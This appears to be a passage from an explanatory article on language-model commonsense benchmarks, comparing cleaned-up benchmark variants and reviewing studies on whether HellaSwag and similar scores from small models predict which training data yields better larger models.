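The cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks (GoldenSwag, the filtered Social IQa and the reworded PIQA) ranked the models much as the originals did and were not reliably better at predicting performance on the outside tasks. This may be because the faulty questions had raised or lowered most models' scores by similar amounts.

The clearest difference favored an original benchmark, WinoGrande. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.883 with the ranking on False Beliefs, compared with 0.351 for *WinoWhat*. Models' preference for common names, which affects *WinoWhat* more, could have added noise to its ranking. *WinoWhat* may still be the better test of whether a model understands a sentence, because results on one outside task aren't enough to rule that out.

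### Choosing training data with small models

Developers often need to predict which of two text collections would produce the better large model without training both large models. This requires a benchmark that gives a clear signal when the models are small, and HellaSwag can do that with little compute.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, each with up to 1 billion parameters, on 25 text collections. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that was better for a small model was also better at the largest size. Averaged over ten benchmarks, results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reliable predictions took much more computing on HellaSwag than on the science benchmark ARC, and predictions on Social IQa were unreliable at every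 size.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) explains such differences with the ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and the noise is how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training, both divided by the average score. HellaSwag has little noise, but the scores of similar-sized models are also close together. Its ratio was 11.8 for models with a billion parameters, compared with 4.2 for PIQA and 21.0 for the easier part of ARC.

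With HellaSwag accuracy as the measure, models with 150 million parameters predicted the order at 1 billion for 74.3% of pairs. The figure rose to 95.3% when Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(correct ending | context) / length of the ending in bytes

This measure ignores the wrong endings, so the adversarial filtering used to select them contributes nothing. It captures only how well the model predicts the right ending, which is a sentence from a caption or a wikiHow article. HellaSwag is most reliable here when it serves as a sample of ordinary text.

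Rankings of training data can also hold after later training. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference works, then compared their accuracy before and after fine-tuning them to follow instructions.

| Benchmark | Correlation, 240 million parameters | Correlation, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.99 |
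| PIQA | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| COPA | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Social IQa | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| WinoGrande | −0.31 | 0.32 |

With nine mixtures, a correlation below about 0.67 could be due to chance, but HellaSwag's is very unlikely to be. A team can measure HellaSwag scores early and expect the ranking of its mixtures to hold, at least for models this small.

All three studies mostly show that results on a benchmark predict later results on the same benchmark. Predicting results on other benchmarks is harder. Fan and colleagues found that training mixtures that raised the score on one commonsense benchmark often lowered it on others. By contrast, the correlation was 0.92 among Gevers and Daelemans's models, which differed greatly in size and quality. When size is fixed and only the training text varies, scores on different benchmarks no longer rise and fall together, as one would expect if general ability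 had produced most of the correlation. Noise in the small models' scores may also be part of the reason.

Chizhov and colleagues consider HellaSwag a weak measure of common sense but accept that it "may still provide a useful engineering signal" alongside other benchmarks. For example, a team training a small model can treat a low score as a sign that something has gone wrong. But a team that picked its training text by HellaSwag scores alone could end up with a model that is worse at PIQA or WinoGrande.
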